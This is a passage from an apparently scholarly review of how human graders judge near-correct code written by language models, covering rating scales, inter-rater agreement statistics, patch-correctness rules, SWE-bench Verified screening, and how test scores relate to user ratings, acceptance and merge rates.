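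The dictionary program could receive almost any of these scores. A grader who misses the fault would give it 4. One who sees the fault and considers how little typing the repair takes would give it 3. One who follows the wording of 2 closely might give it 2, because the repair makes the line a third longer. An expert could defend a 1, since writing one correct line may take less time than checking and repairing someone else's. In a program of a hundred lines, the same repair would fit the description of 3 much more clearly.

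Other scales leave out some of the steps. *StatLLM* (2025) evaluates programs in SAS, another language for statistics, and divides the grading among three groups. One group reads the SAS log for each program and gives the full ten points for executability if there are no errors or warnings. A program with a silent fault like the one in the dictionary example would get all ten, and could lose points only from the graders who check whether the code meets its objectives.

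In the questionnaire in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, developers rate how far they agree with 14 statements, including one that the code's functions would be easy to modify. A Python programmer would probably agree strongly that the dictionary program is easy to modify, whether or not they had noticed what needed modifying.

A questionnaire can also ask graders separately whether they would use the code, whether they understand it and whether they think it is correct. Someone who has found the fault in the dictionary program might understand it perfectly, consider it wrong, and still be ready to use it. The question needs to specify whether "use" means running the code as it stands or correcting it first, because the answer depends on which is meant. METR asked maintainers how far a patch had got towards being mergeable, which at least made clear that there could be work left to do.

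The table shows where the program would probably end up under each wording.

| Question or rule | Grader sees the fault | Grader misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Miah and Zhu's guideline: correct, or a minor edit away? | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Miah and Zhu's procedure: correct? | Ask again | Satisfactory |
| Scale used by Evtikhiev and colleagues: how helpful, from 0 to 4? | Usually 3, arguably 2 or 1 | 4 |
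| *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*: does an error message reveal the fault? | No repair | No repair |
| *StatLLM*: does the code run without errors or warnings? | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Would you use this code? | Yes, after an edit, if the question allows one | Yes |

Almost all the verdicts in the right-hand column are favorable. As with the ratings that Dibia and colleagues collected, we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether graders forgave the fault or never saw it. Asking graders to write down the fault or repair it would distinguish the two cases.

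### The grader, the reference solution and the intended use

Inexperience with Python can make a grader too generous before they discover a fault and too harsh afterwards. A beginner may read `if v` as "if there is a value" and conclude that the line is right. After learning that it drops zeros, the same beginner might think the program needs a lot of work, because they don't know that `is not None` exists. An experienced programmer is more likely to recognize the pattern and knows that the repair takes seconds.

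Of the 16 graders whom Evtikhiev and colleagues recruited to judge short Python programs, three had used Python for less than two years and seven for at least four. All were doing research in computer science, so even the least experienced knew more about programming than many people who ask a chatbot for code.

Graders sometimes need knowledge beyond programming. Another set of programs described cards from the video game Hearthstone, and a grader who doesn't know what a card should do can't tell whether its code is right, however well they know Python. Two of the four graders had played the game for at least three years, and the other two had learned the rules from videos and manuals.

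A reference solution makes the fault in the dictionary program easy to find, because the two lines are the same up to `if v`. It also makes the repair look trivial, because the reference contains the missing words. Seeing the reference may therefore make a strict grader less willing to accept the program, and may make a lenient grader who would have struggled to fix it more willing. A user without a reference has to think of testing a zero to find the fault.

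The intended use can change the verdict even when two graders agree on the fault and the repair. If the dictionary maps employees' names to office addresses, and nobody has an empty address, `if v` and `if v is not None` give the same result, so the user can reasonably treat the program as correct. With the survey answers, `if v` doubles an average, and a grader who thinks the user might miss the fault has good reason to reject the program.

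The error matters more if the dictionary holds a person's settings for an app. Suppose it contains {'share_location': False, 'theme': None}, where False means the person has turned location sharing off and None means they have not chosen a theme. The program should remove only the theme, but it removes both. If the app shares locations by default, it will share this person's location against their wishes. One of the IBM engineers said that before putting generated code into a production system, he would need about the same trust in it as in code that a colleague had reviewed. A grader with that standard would want the 12 characters added before accepting the program.

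## How far do graders agree, and what do written guidelines change?

Two graders can find the same fault in a program and agree on the repair, yet disagree about whether the program is satisfactory. A study that relies on graders therefore has to show that their verdicts are reliable, meaning other graders would agree with them, and valid, meaning users would. A guideline can make verdicts reliable without making them valid. If graders must reject every program with a fault, they will agree almost perfectly, provided they find the faults, but they will reject the dictionary program that many users would be glad to repair.

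### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It looks high whenever one verdict is common. Two graders who each accept a random 90% of programs will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

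Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 20 near-correct and 20 wrong. Two graders accept all the correct programs and reject all the wrong ones. They have no settled view of the near-correct ones, and each accepts them at random half the time. On average, their verdicts fall like this:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader accepts** | 65 | 5 |
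| **First grader rejects** | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 90 programs. Each accepts 70, so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, and kappa is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76.

On the 20 near-correct programs, the two graders agree on ten, as often as they would by chance, so kappa is 0. The overall kappa of 0.76 comes entirely from the other 80 programs, on which they agree. If the model had written 75 correct programs, 5 near-correct ones and 20 wrong ones, the same graders would have had a kappa of 0.93.

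On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, 0.76 falls in the "substantial" range, which runs from 0.61 to 0.80. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) treats 0.6 as acceptable but recommends at least 0.8. A reader who saw only the 0.76 would not know that the graders were deciding at random on every program for which the guideline mattered.

A low kappa can also mislead. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two researchers labeled the kinds of information in the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether an issue included a summary, yet kappa was close to zero. Nearly every issue has a summary, so two people would agree about as often by chance. The researchers disagreed on only about 17 of the 500 issues, and the paper sensibly reports both kappa and the agreement rate.

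Cohen's kappa compares two graders, and a variant called Fleiss' kappa handles more. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, is more flexible. It allows for missing grades and for ordered scales, on which an A and a B count as a smaller disagreement than an A and an F. Krippendorff advises relying on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. In the example, alpha is also about 0.76.

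These figures don't show why graders disagree. If one grader always accepts near-correct programs and the other always rejects them, they agree on 80 programs, with a kappa of 0.55. In a large pool of graders split equally between these standards, the average pair would agree on 90%, as the coin-tossers do. Asking people to grade the same programs again some weeks later would separate the two cases, because coin-tossers would contradict themselves on half the near-correct programs, while people with a fixed standard would repeat their verdicts.

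### Independent developers and the makers of repair tools

Researchers in automated program repair faced this problem before language models became common. Their tools produced patches that passed the tests, and someone, often the people who had built the tool, had to decide which patches were correct.

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, compared such labels with those of 35 professional developers. Five developers judged each of 189 patches from eight repair tools. They saw the generated patch beside the original human fix and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two were semantically equivalent (had the same effect).

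All five developers gave the same answer for 118 patches (62.4%). The average kappa between two developers was 0.69, and alpha was 0.73. This agreement is moderately good, but the question was easier than asking whether a patch is satisfactory, because it came with a reference solution and did not allow for minor edits.

Developers disagreed more often about patches that the majority judged correct than about those it judged incorrect. At least one developer answered no for 12 of the 35 patches judged correct (34%), and at least one answered yes for 20 of the 152 judged incorrect (13%).

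The toolmakers' labels matched the majority's for 88.8% of patches, with a kappa of 0.70. This is about the same as the kappa between two developers, although matching a majority is easier because a vote removes some individual mistakes. The toolmakers were more lenient than the developers, who rejected 10 of the 43 patches that the toolmakers had labelled correct. The toolmakers rejected only two patches that the developers accepted. Overall agreement was still high because most of the patches were plainly wrong and everyone labelled them as wrong.

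Le and colleagues then asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five changed to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one objected to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from carelessness, and a smaller part from different standards. But the developers could have guessed from the request that something was wrong, and nobody asked those in the majority to reconsider.

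Extra tests provide some independent evidence that the majority was usually right about the bad patches. Le and colleagues generated these tests with two tools and exposed 51 faulty patches. The majority had rejected all 51, while the toolmakers had labelled one correct and three "unknown". The tests missed about two-thirds of the patches that the majority rejected, so they could not have replaced the developers.

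Even a unanimous panel can be wrong about what a project needs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the 35 developers did not maintain the projects. Their consensus is an outside opinion and cannot directly reveal requirements that the maintainers never wrote down.

### Rules for calling a patch correct

Repair researchers usually called a patch correct if it was "semantically similar" to the developer's fix, without defining how similar it had to be. In *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020) tried to make the standard explicit. They examined patches that the makers of six tools had labelled correct to identify which differences from the developer's fix the toolmakers had accepted.

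Their paper prints ten resulting rules. A patch may, for example,

- raise the right exception with a different error message,
- repeat the code of a boundary check instead of calling the function that performs it,
- leave in redundant code that the developer removed, or
- check for missing values in more places than the developer did.

Liu and colleagues then ran 16 repair tools on 395 Java bugs. They counted a passing patch as correct only if it was identical to the developer's or fell under one of the rules. The share of passing patches that were correct by this standard ranged from 3% to 77% across the tools.

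Someone who disagrees with a verdict can now point to the rule behind it. But the rules summarize how toolmakers usually judge patches, and Le and colleagues had found that toolmakers could be too generous. A maintainer might well refuse a patch that copies a boundary check into a second place, because anyone who later changes the limit must remember to change it in both places. The rules can also be too strict. Liu and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, so a good patch may differ from the developer's in a way that no rule covers.

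Explicit rules also spread to later papers. *MultiMend* (2025), which describes a repair tool, cites Liu and colleagues for its criteria. One of its authors judged the patches and consulted another only when unsure, so no one else would have checked a judgment that was confident but wrong.

### Changing the guideline

The most relevant experiment comes from Google. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the paper's authors judged 52 generated patches for five bugs. All the patches made the failing test pass. For each bug, each rater read the bug report and the human fix, then wrote a rubric listing what a valid patch must do. The raters judged every patch twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's.

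| Who judged | Rubric | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters | Each used their own | 0.31 |
| One rater, twice | Their own and a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters | The same one | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters | Rubrics the first three wrote together | 0.66 |

In this experiment, grades from two people using the same rubric were more consistent than grades from one person using two different rubrics.

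The first three raters wrote the rubrics together. Each rubric states the cause of the bug, lists the requirements and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. The 0.66 figure is the most persuasive because the three new raters had taken no part in the earlier work. The sample is small, though, and with about ten patches per bug, a single disputed requirement can change the verdicts on all of them.

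Shi and colleagues also had authors judge 115 patches for 48 bugs with shared rubrics. The three raters agreed unanimously on 81 patches (70.4%), and alpha was 0.60, below Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. For 15 of the 34 disputed patches, a rater overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Another nine disputes were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, eight came from unclear or conflicting wording, and only two were about whether the code worked. A better rubric might have prevented about half of the disputes, and more careful reading might have prevented most of the rest.

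An experiment outside programming found a larger effect. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their kappa was 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15.

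People disagree more about whether a post is hateful than about whether a patch is valid, so the effect may not be the same size for code. But the result for the short definition is a reason for caution about a guideline like Miah and Zhu's, which accepts a program that a "minor edit" would fix without saying what counts as minor. Graders who understand such a phrase only roughly may apply the standard they already had.

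Sharing a longer rubric does not always help graders agree, either. For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues recruited 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, to grade first-year Java projects with the course rubric. Groups of four graded the same 40 projects. The average alpha was 0.22 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation.

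Alpha overstates the disagreement here because most projects received high grades. Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by lopsided grades, is 0.63 for correctness. Even so, four graders gave one project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+. The program opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two graders penalized this heavily, and the other two gave more weight to what the program did well.

The graders disagreed most about middling work, where the rubric is vague. It gives a C for correctness if a program violates "minor details" of the task and a D if it leaves "some tasks" incomplete. A near-correct program would fall in this range.

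Messer and colleagues also put the same project in both batches of grading. Of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Across all 28 graders, the two correctness grades differed by an average of 1.8 steps (A to B+ is two steps), yet 24 said they had graded consistently. Some of the disagreement between graders therefore came from their own inconsistency. Most of the graders had never graded before, and the projects were open-ended, so professional developers judging short programs would probably be more consistent.

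Researchers often report that agreement rose after they revised a guideline, but this is limited evidence that the revision caused the rise. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), three annotators labelled conversations between programmers and AI assistants with a kappa of 0.62. After they discussed the cases and narrowed one category, kappa was 0.72. The interval around the second figure, 0.56 to 0.83, includes the first, and the annotators had already discussed the same conversations. A fair test would give the old and new guidelines to different people who had seen neither.

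Agreement also depends on what graders are asked to judge. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), two annotators looked for mistakes that language models made while repairing programs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for mistakes in the repair itself but only 0.49 for mistakes in the model's understanding of the bug. Graders who agree on whether code is correct may therefore still disagree on whether it is satisfactory.

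### Combining the grades in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a deliberately strict way of reaching a single verdict when graders disagree. The 93 Python developers who screened the 1,699 problems judged the problems and tests, not generated code. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly each description was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 0 or 1 meant no issue or a minor one, and a 2 or 3 meant that the problem should be discarded.

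OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 problems, and developers had to pass a test based on these before they could take part. Three developers then rated each problem, and the most severe rating counted, so one developer could remove a problem that the other two thought was fine. OpenAI also removed problems with other serious flaws, bringing the total removed to 68.3%. Developers flagged 61.1% of all problems for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, some for both.

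An example of the discarded kind came from scikit-learn. A function ignored one of its settings, and the test required a warning with the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model had no access to. Under the rules Liu and colleagues collected, a different error message would not make a patch incorrect.

The 68.3% counts problems that at least one of three developers would discard, so the share for a typical developer is probably lower. If each developer independently flagged 32% of problems, at least one of them would flag 68%. Real developers' judgements overlap, so the typical share was probably between 32% and 68%.

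To compare different rules, suppose that each developer wrongly flags 10% of sound problems and misses 30% of flawed ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Discard a problem if | Sound problems discarded | Flawed problems kept |
|---|---|---|
| any of the three flags it | 27% | 3% |
| at least two flag it | 3% | 22% |
| all three flag it | 0.1% | 66% |

OpenAI had more problems than it needed, so it could reasonably discard sound ones to keep out flawed ones. The 2026 audit described earlier still found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems that remained. Epoch AI had estimated a lower rate partly because three people had checked every problem. But three people can miss a flaw for the same reason, and in that case a fourth opinion adds little. The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing, which may have helped the reviewers see where a test was unfair.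 When a reviewer flagged a problem, OpenAI had a second team check it, which guards against false alarms without letting a majority overrule the one person who noticed a flaw.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extends SWE-bench to other programming languages. It used the same written guidelines as OpenAI's screening, but with two annotators per problem. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 problems, about two-thirds, compared with about one-third in OpenAI's screening. The number of annotators is only one possible reason for the difference, because the problems were different and had already been through other filters. Even so, the shared guidelines are not enough to conclude that the two teams were equally strict.

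### Other ways to combine grades, and how many to collect

Studies that grade patches combine graders' labels in several other ways. For *RepairLLaMA* (2023), two authors labelled each patch independently and a third broke ties, in effect a majority vote. For *A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair* (2021), a patch counted as correct only if two authors both accepted it. Their kappa was 0.98, but they were judging their own tool, so the figure does not rule out a shared bias.

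The method of combining graders' verdicts can change a model's score even when the individual grades stay the same. If three graders judge the 100 programs in the worked case, the model scores 62.5% when all three must accept a program, 70% when a majority must, and 77.5% when one acceptance is enough.

Other teams resolve disagreements through discussion. The two annotators in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* settled their conflicts in meetings with two more of the paper's authors, who had over nine and over fifteen years of research experience. Discussion is good for catching overlooked requirements, but a junior grader with a reasonable objection may give way to a senior one. The final labels will show complete agreement in either case, so only the agreement before discussion shows how far the graders agree on their own.

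The number of grades an item needs depends on their purpose. Three to five are usually enough to catch careless mistakes. If each grader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time with three graders and 99% with five.

Majority voting works much less well when graders differ in opinion. If 60% of users would accept a near-correct program, a majority of three graders accepts it only 65% of the time, and a majority of five only 68%. The vote also reduces a 60–40 split among users to a yes or no.

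A study needs far more graders to estimate how users are divided. When half of all users would accept a program, the share of *n* graders who accept it has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*). That is 29 percentage points for three graders, 22 for five, 11 for twenty and 5 for a hundred. Röttger and colleagues similarly conclude that representing the range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. They mention a study with 641 annotators that could cover only 15 examples.

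If the aim is only to score a model, it is better to grade more programs than to grade each one more often. Suppose a study can collect only 300 grades, from many different people, and the model's programs have the same mix as in the worked case. The standard error of the average acceptance rate is about 2.6 points with one grade on each of 300 programs, and 5.3 points with five grades on each of 60. But agreement can't be measured with only one grade per program, so a sensible compromise is to grade most programs once and a random subset several times. Dibia and colleagues had two ratings for most programs, which was enough to measure average agreement but not to show how opinion was divided on any one program.

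### Precise rules or free judgement?

A precise rule makes results comparable because another team can later apply it to another model. When two graders disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule has a gap to fill. Röttger and colleagues add that people can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with a standard that exists only in a grader's head.

But high agreement does not show that the rule is a good one. In the worked case, kappa is 1 whether graders all reject every near-correct program or all accept every one, yet the model scores 60% under the first rule and 80% under the second.

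Written rubrics can set a questionable threshold for validity, as the Google rubrics show. In the printed example, a program reads a variable before setting it. A valid patch must set the variable to the right value in the class definition, using a feature introduced in C++11. A patch that set the same value in every constructor would stop the error but still be invalid. Google may have good reasons to insist on its house style, but a user elsewhere might not care about it.

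A language model drafted the rubrics for the larger Google study, and human reviewers had to loosen 10 of the 50 because those rubrics favored fixes that mirrored the original. The reviewers also deleted requirements they considered superfluous, such as one that changes must be minimal. Shi and colleagues saw how often raters disagreed about unnecessary changes and proposed a universal rule that any patch containing them is invalid. This rule would probably raise agreement, but it would also reject some patches that toolmakers had been willing to call correct even though they added extra checks for missing values.

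A rule can produce agreement by giving all doubtful cases the same label. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), annotators classified how AI models changed their answers in conversation. When agreement in a pilot fell short, the researchers tightened the rubric in three ways, including a rule to label ambiguous cases "capitulation". Kappa then ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. The equivalent rule for code would be to reject whenever in doubt, which would make graders more consistent but also lower the model's score.

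Grading without written guidelines preserves differences of opinion that a rule would remove, such as those between experts and beginners. If the graders resemble the users, the share of graders who accept a program estimates the share of users who would be satisfied with it. A rule written in advance cannot provide that estimate.

However, free judgement mixes these differences with mistakes, because a grader who forgives a fault gives the same answer as one who misses it. Graders may also differ from users. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, and another group of maintainers might have accepted more or fewer.

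Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should choose one approach and say which. The least useful data come from a guideline that sounds like a rule but leaves the decision to the grader. For generated code, a study can avoid much of the conflict by splitting the question. Graders can follow precise rules to record whether the program meets the specification, what the fault is and how long the repair took. Disagreement over these answers is mostly error to correct. Graders can then use their own judgement to say whether they would accept the program, and disagreement at this stage is evidence of how users differ.

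### What a study should report

The first thing to publish is the guideline, word for word, with its examples and a note of what graders could see, such as a reference solution or test results. A description like "Graders judged whether the code was acceptable" is not enough for others to reproduce the threshold for acceptable code. It also helps if graders record which part of the guideline they based each verdict on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally keep no such record, so nobody can later tell whether an annotator applied the wrong rule or applied the right one differently.

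A study should report both percentage agreement and kappa or alpha, calculated before the graders discuss their grades, with a separate figure for borderline programs. The researchers should decide in advance which programs are borderline, for instance those that fail a test but have a known one-line repair, because choosing the programs that graders disagreed about would guarantee low agreement. They also need enough borderline programs, since with 20, as in the worked case, a measured kappa of 0 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4.

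Le and colleagues recommend publishing the labels so that others can check them. Individual grades on an ordered scale are more useful than pooled or yes-or-no grades. OpenAI released its developers' ratings along with SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who finds the filter too strict can choose another cut-off.

Finally, evaluations should report results at more than one threshold. Suppose the model in the worked case is compared with another that writes 65 correct programs, 5 near-correct ones and 30 wrong ones. The second model scores higher if only correct programs count (65% to 60%), but the first scores higher if near-correct programs count too (80% to 70%). An expert who repairs small faults quickly may prefer the first model, while someone who cannot check the code may prefer the second.

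## Do test scores predict what users keep and prefer?

Researchers can also study satisfaction without giving graders a guideline, by counting users' votes, collecting star ratings, or checking whether generated code is still in a project months later. Some researchers find that these records agree closely with test scores, while others find almost no agreement.

Part of the conflict comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a program that passes its tests is more likely to satisfy its user than one that fails. On the first, Dibia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between test results and value ratings. The second is whether users prefer the models with the highest test scores, where reported correlations range from 0.92 to slightly below zero. Together, the studies suggest that test scores separate strong models from weak ones but don't reliably rank models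 of similar ability.

### One program or a whole model

Test scores can rank models perfectly yet predict only moderately well whether a user will be satisfied with a single program. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of the programs that pass their tests and 40% of those that fail, whichever model wrote them. Six models have pass rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Users are satisfied with 60% of the weakest model's programs (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4), 65% of the next model's and 85% of the strongest model's. Satisfaction rises by five points for every ten points of test score, so with enough programs from each model, the correlation across models is 1. For single programs it is only about 0.53, because users dislike some programs that pass and like many that fail. Averaging over hundreds of programs from each model evens out these exceptions.

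The exceptions cancel only if they are equally common for every model. Suppose users again like 90% of the passing programs from each model. Model X passes 70% of the time and users like 20% of its failures, while model Y passes 60% of the time and users like 60% of its failures. X then satisfies users 69% of the time and Y 78%. Users prefer Y, even though they like each model's passing programs more often than its failing ones.

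How well test scores predict users' preferences also depends on which models are compared. Differences in style or speed will rarely change users' ranking of models whose pass rates range from 30% to 90%, but they can easily decide the ranking when all the pass rates lie between 80% and 84%.

### A correlation from six models

The 0.92 comes from *Beyond Pass@k*, a paper in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The figure relates pass@1 to the score for readability, style and ease of review mentioned earlier, which the paper calls the Human-Centric Composite Score. The researchers calculated it on 1,800 coding tasks.

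The correlation is calculated across only six model families, and its precision depends on that number rather than on how many tasks there were or how many developers annotated the code. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 on six points runs from about 0.43 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be almost perfect or fairly loose.

The paper also shows that the composite score and pass@1 don't always move together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite score of the base models but not the highest pass@1. Training a model on pairs of better and worse code, ranked by the composite score, raised that score by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by only 0.01.

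Reviewers spent 28% less time on code optimized for the composite score, and the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points. In the cost model described earlier, this would reduce the reading time and the chance of missing a fault. But the score does not measure whether anyone used or kept the code.

Small samples of models are a common problem. *AgentPulse* (2026) ranks coding agents by signals such as public adoption and comments on social media. Only 11 of its agents had published scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the paper describes its comparison with those scores as exploratory. With 11 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level. Two of the paper's three example rank changes, for OpenAI Codex and Devin, arose because these closed-source agents had no observable adoption figures.

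### Votes between two answers

Voting websites provide larger samples. On LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. *SWE-IF*, which first appeared in 2025 as Vibe Checker, uses ratings based on over 800,000 votes on coding answers.

The study added instructions that a program can check to existing benchmark problems, such as keeping every line under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function. It then combined the test score with the score for following instructions and looked for the weighting that best matched the ratings. On practical programming tasks, the best weighting gave instruction following 40% when the study correlated the scores themselves, and 70% when it correlated only the rankings.

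The best mixture of the two scores can't do worse than either score alone, because the researchers also tried weights of 0% and 100%. The improvement from mixing them would be more convincing if the researchers had tested the chosen weights on models that weren't used to choose them. The comparison of the separate scores doesn't depend on any chosen weight. On practical tasks, the instruction-following score matched the ranking of models better than the test score did, by more than 0.1, but the test score matched it better on competition problems.

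People who vote on a website may never use the answers they judge. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes inside the code editor instead. Its extension showed two suggestions from different models, one above the other, and the programmer accepted one with a keystroke or kept typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

The resulting ranking was almost uncorrelated with the rankings from three test-based benchmarks (−0.15 to 0.10), but its correlation with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then known, was 0.62. Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback probably captures something the benchmarks miss.

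Ten models are too few to be sure of this. Even if all ten appear in each comparison, a correlation of 0.10 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.57 to 0.69, and one of 0.62 has an interval of −0.02 to 0.90. Five of the models were also so close in the voting that their order means little.

The tasks also differed. Most suggestions had to fit between existing lines of code, while only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions required this. Chat models of the time did it badly, often repeating code or getting the format wrong. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is enough time to see that code fits but often too little to find a fault like the one in the anagram program.

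### Working speed and star ratings

A model that users vote for may not help them finish sooner. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants, 80% of them students, 35 minutes to work through short coding tasks. Some worked alone, and the others had one of seven models, either as autocomplete or in a chat window.

Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with CodeLlama-34b 64 less and those with GPT-4o 60 less. Those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model on the benchmarks, took 10 seconds more. Only the difference for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between any groups.

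Users of higher-scoring models worked faster, but not in proportion to the scores. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. The models are old and the exercises were short, so these percentages are a poor guide to current tools. The pattern still makes sense, because a better model cannot shorten the time a person needs to understand the task.

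*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that users can prefer the model with lower test scores. It studies people doing their own work with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The system chose a model at random for each conversation and prompted the user for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent finished a stretch of work. The study covers about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, of which 1,747 received a rating.

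Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher than GPT-5 by 7.8%, although GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks compared. When each benchmark was matched with the most similar kind of user task, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 in four of the seven pairs. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 was 19% ahead on the benchmark but 17.9% behind in user ratings.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues also correlate the seven differences in ratings with the seven differences in benchmark scores. They report a correlation of 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the differences they print give a correlation of about +0.30. With only seven data points, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. GPT-5's lower overall rating is therefore much better evidence of a mismatch than the negative correlation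 they emphasize.

Users rated only about 5% of sessions. A method called PULSE makes use of the other sessions by predicting their missing ratings with a statistical model, based on 15 features that include the user's tone and whether the agent had uploaded its code. It then uses the real ratings to correct for systematic errors in the predictions. This narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike apart from the missing rating, which is somewhat doubtful because users who gave ratings sent more messages than those who did not.

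How users rate a session is also only loosely related to whether they keep its code. The correlation between the rating and the agent uploading the code to the project's shared copy was 0.12.

### Accepting a suggestion

The easiest trace to collect is acceptance, the share of displayed suggestions that a programmer inserts into the file. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) compared acceptance with later traces of Copilot use. They matched 2,047 survey responses with records of how each person had used the tool.

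The researchers checked each accepted suggestion after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. A suggestion was "unchanged" if it was still there exactly as accepted, and "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the original was less than 33%. They included the second category because a long suggestion can be useful even if it needs a few edits.

Similar repairs can fall on different sides of this limit. A programmer who adds ` is not None` to the dictionary program inserts 12 characters into a line of 37, so the suggestion still counts as mostly unchanged. One who changes `A = B` to `A = B[:]` inserts three characters into a line of five, so the suggestion does not count. If neither programmer notices the fault, both suggestions count as unchanged.

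In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, users accepted 27% of suggestions. A person's acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with their answers about productivity, higher than any measure of whether the code stayed. The researchers conclude that acceptance is suitable for rough monitoring, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those answers. The answers also describe how productive people felt, which can differ from measured time, as it did in METR's 2025 trial.

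In *The RealHumanEval*, a model's acceptance rate and its effect on speed did not always agree. Participants accepted 15% of autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, 9% from CodeLlama-7b and 5% from CodeLlama-34b, but CodeLlama-34b seemed to save time and CodeLlama-7b did not. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. Participants complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language.

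People also accept suggestions for reasons other than approval. Some insert the code to read it with syntax highlighting and then delete it at once, and others plan to check it later. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b lasted more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, so this measure fits the benchmark scores better than acceptance does. But a minute is short compared with the fifteen minutes over which Liang and colleagues counted abandoned suggestions.

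### Merging a pull request

Merging a pull request is a more deliberate decision than accepting a code suggestion with a keystroke. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, most of them by five coding agents and the rest by people. Calculated from the paper's counts, the merge rates were 83% for OpenAI Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for GitHub Copilot, compared with 76% for people.

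These percentages are a poor way to rank the agents' code, because users chose which agent to give each task and the agents worked in different projects. An agent will also have a higher merge rate if its users discard bad attempts before opening a pull request than if it opens one before anyone has looked at the code.

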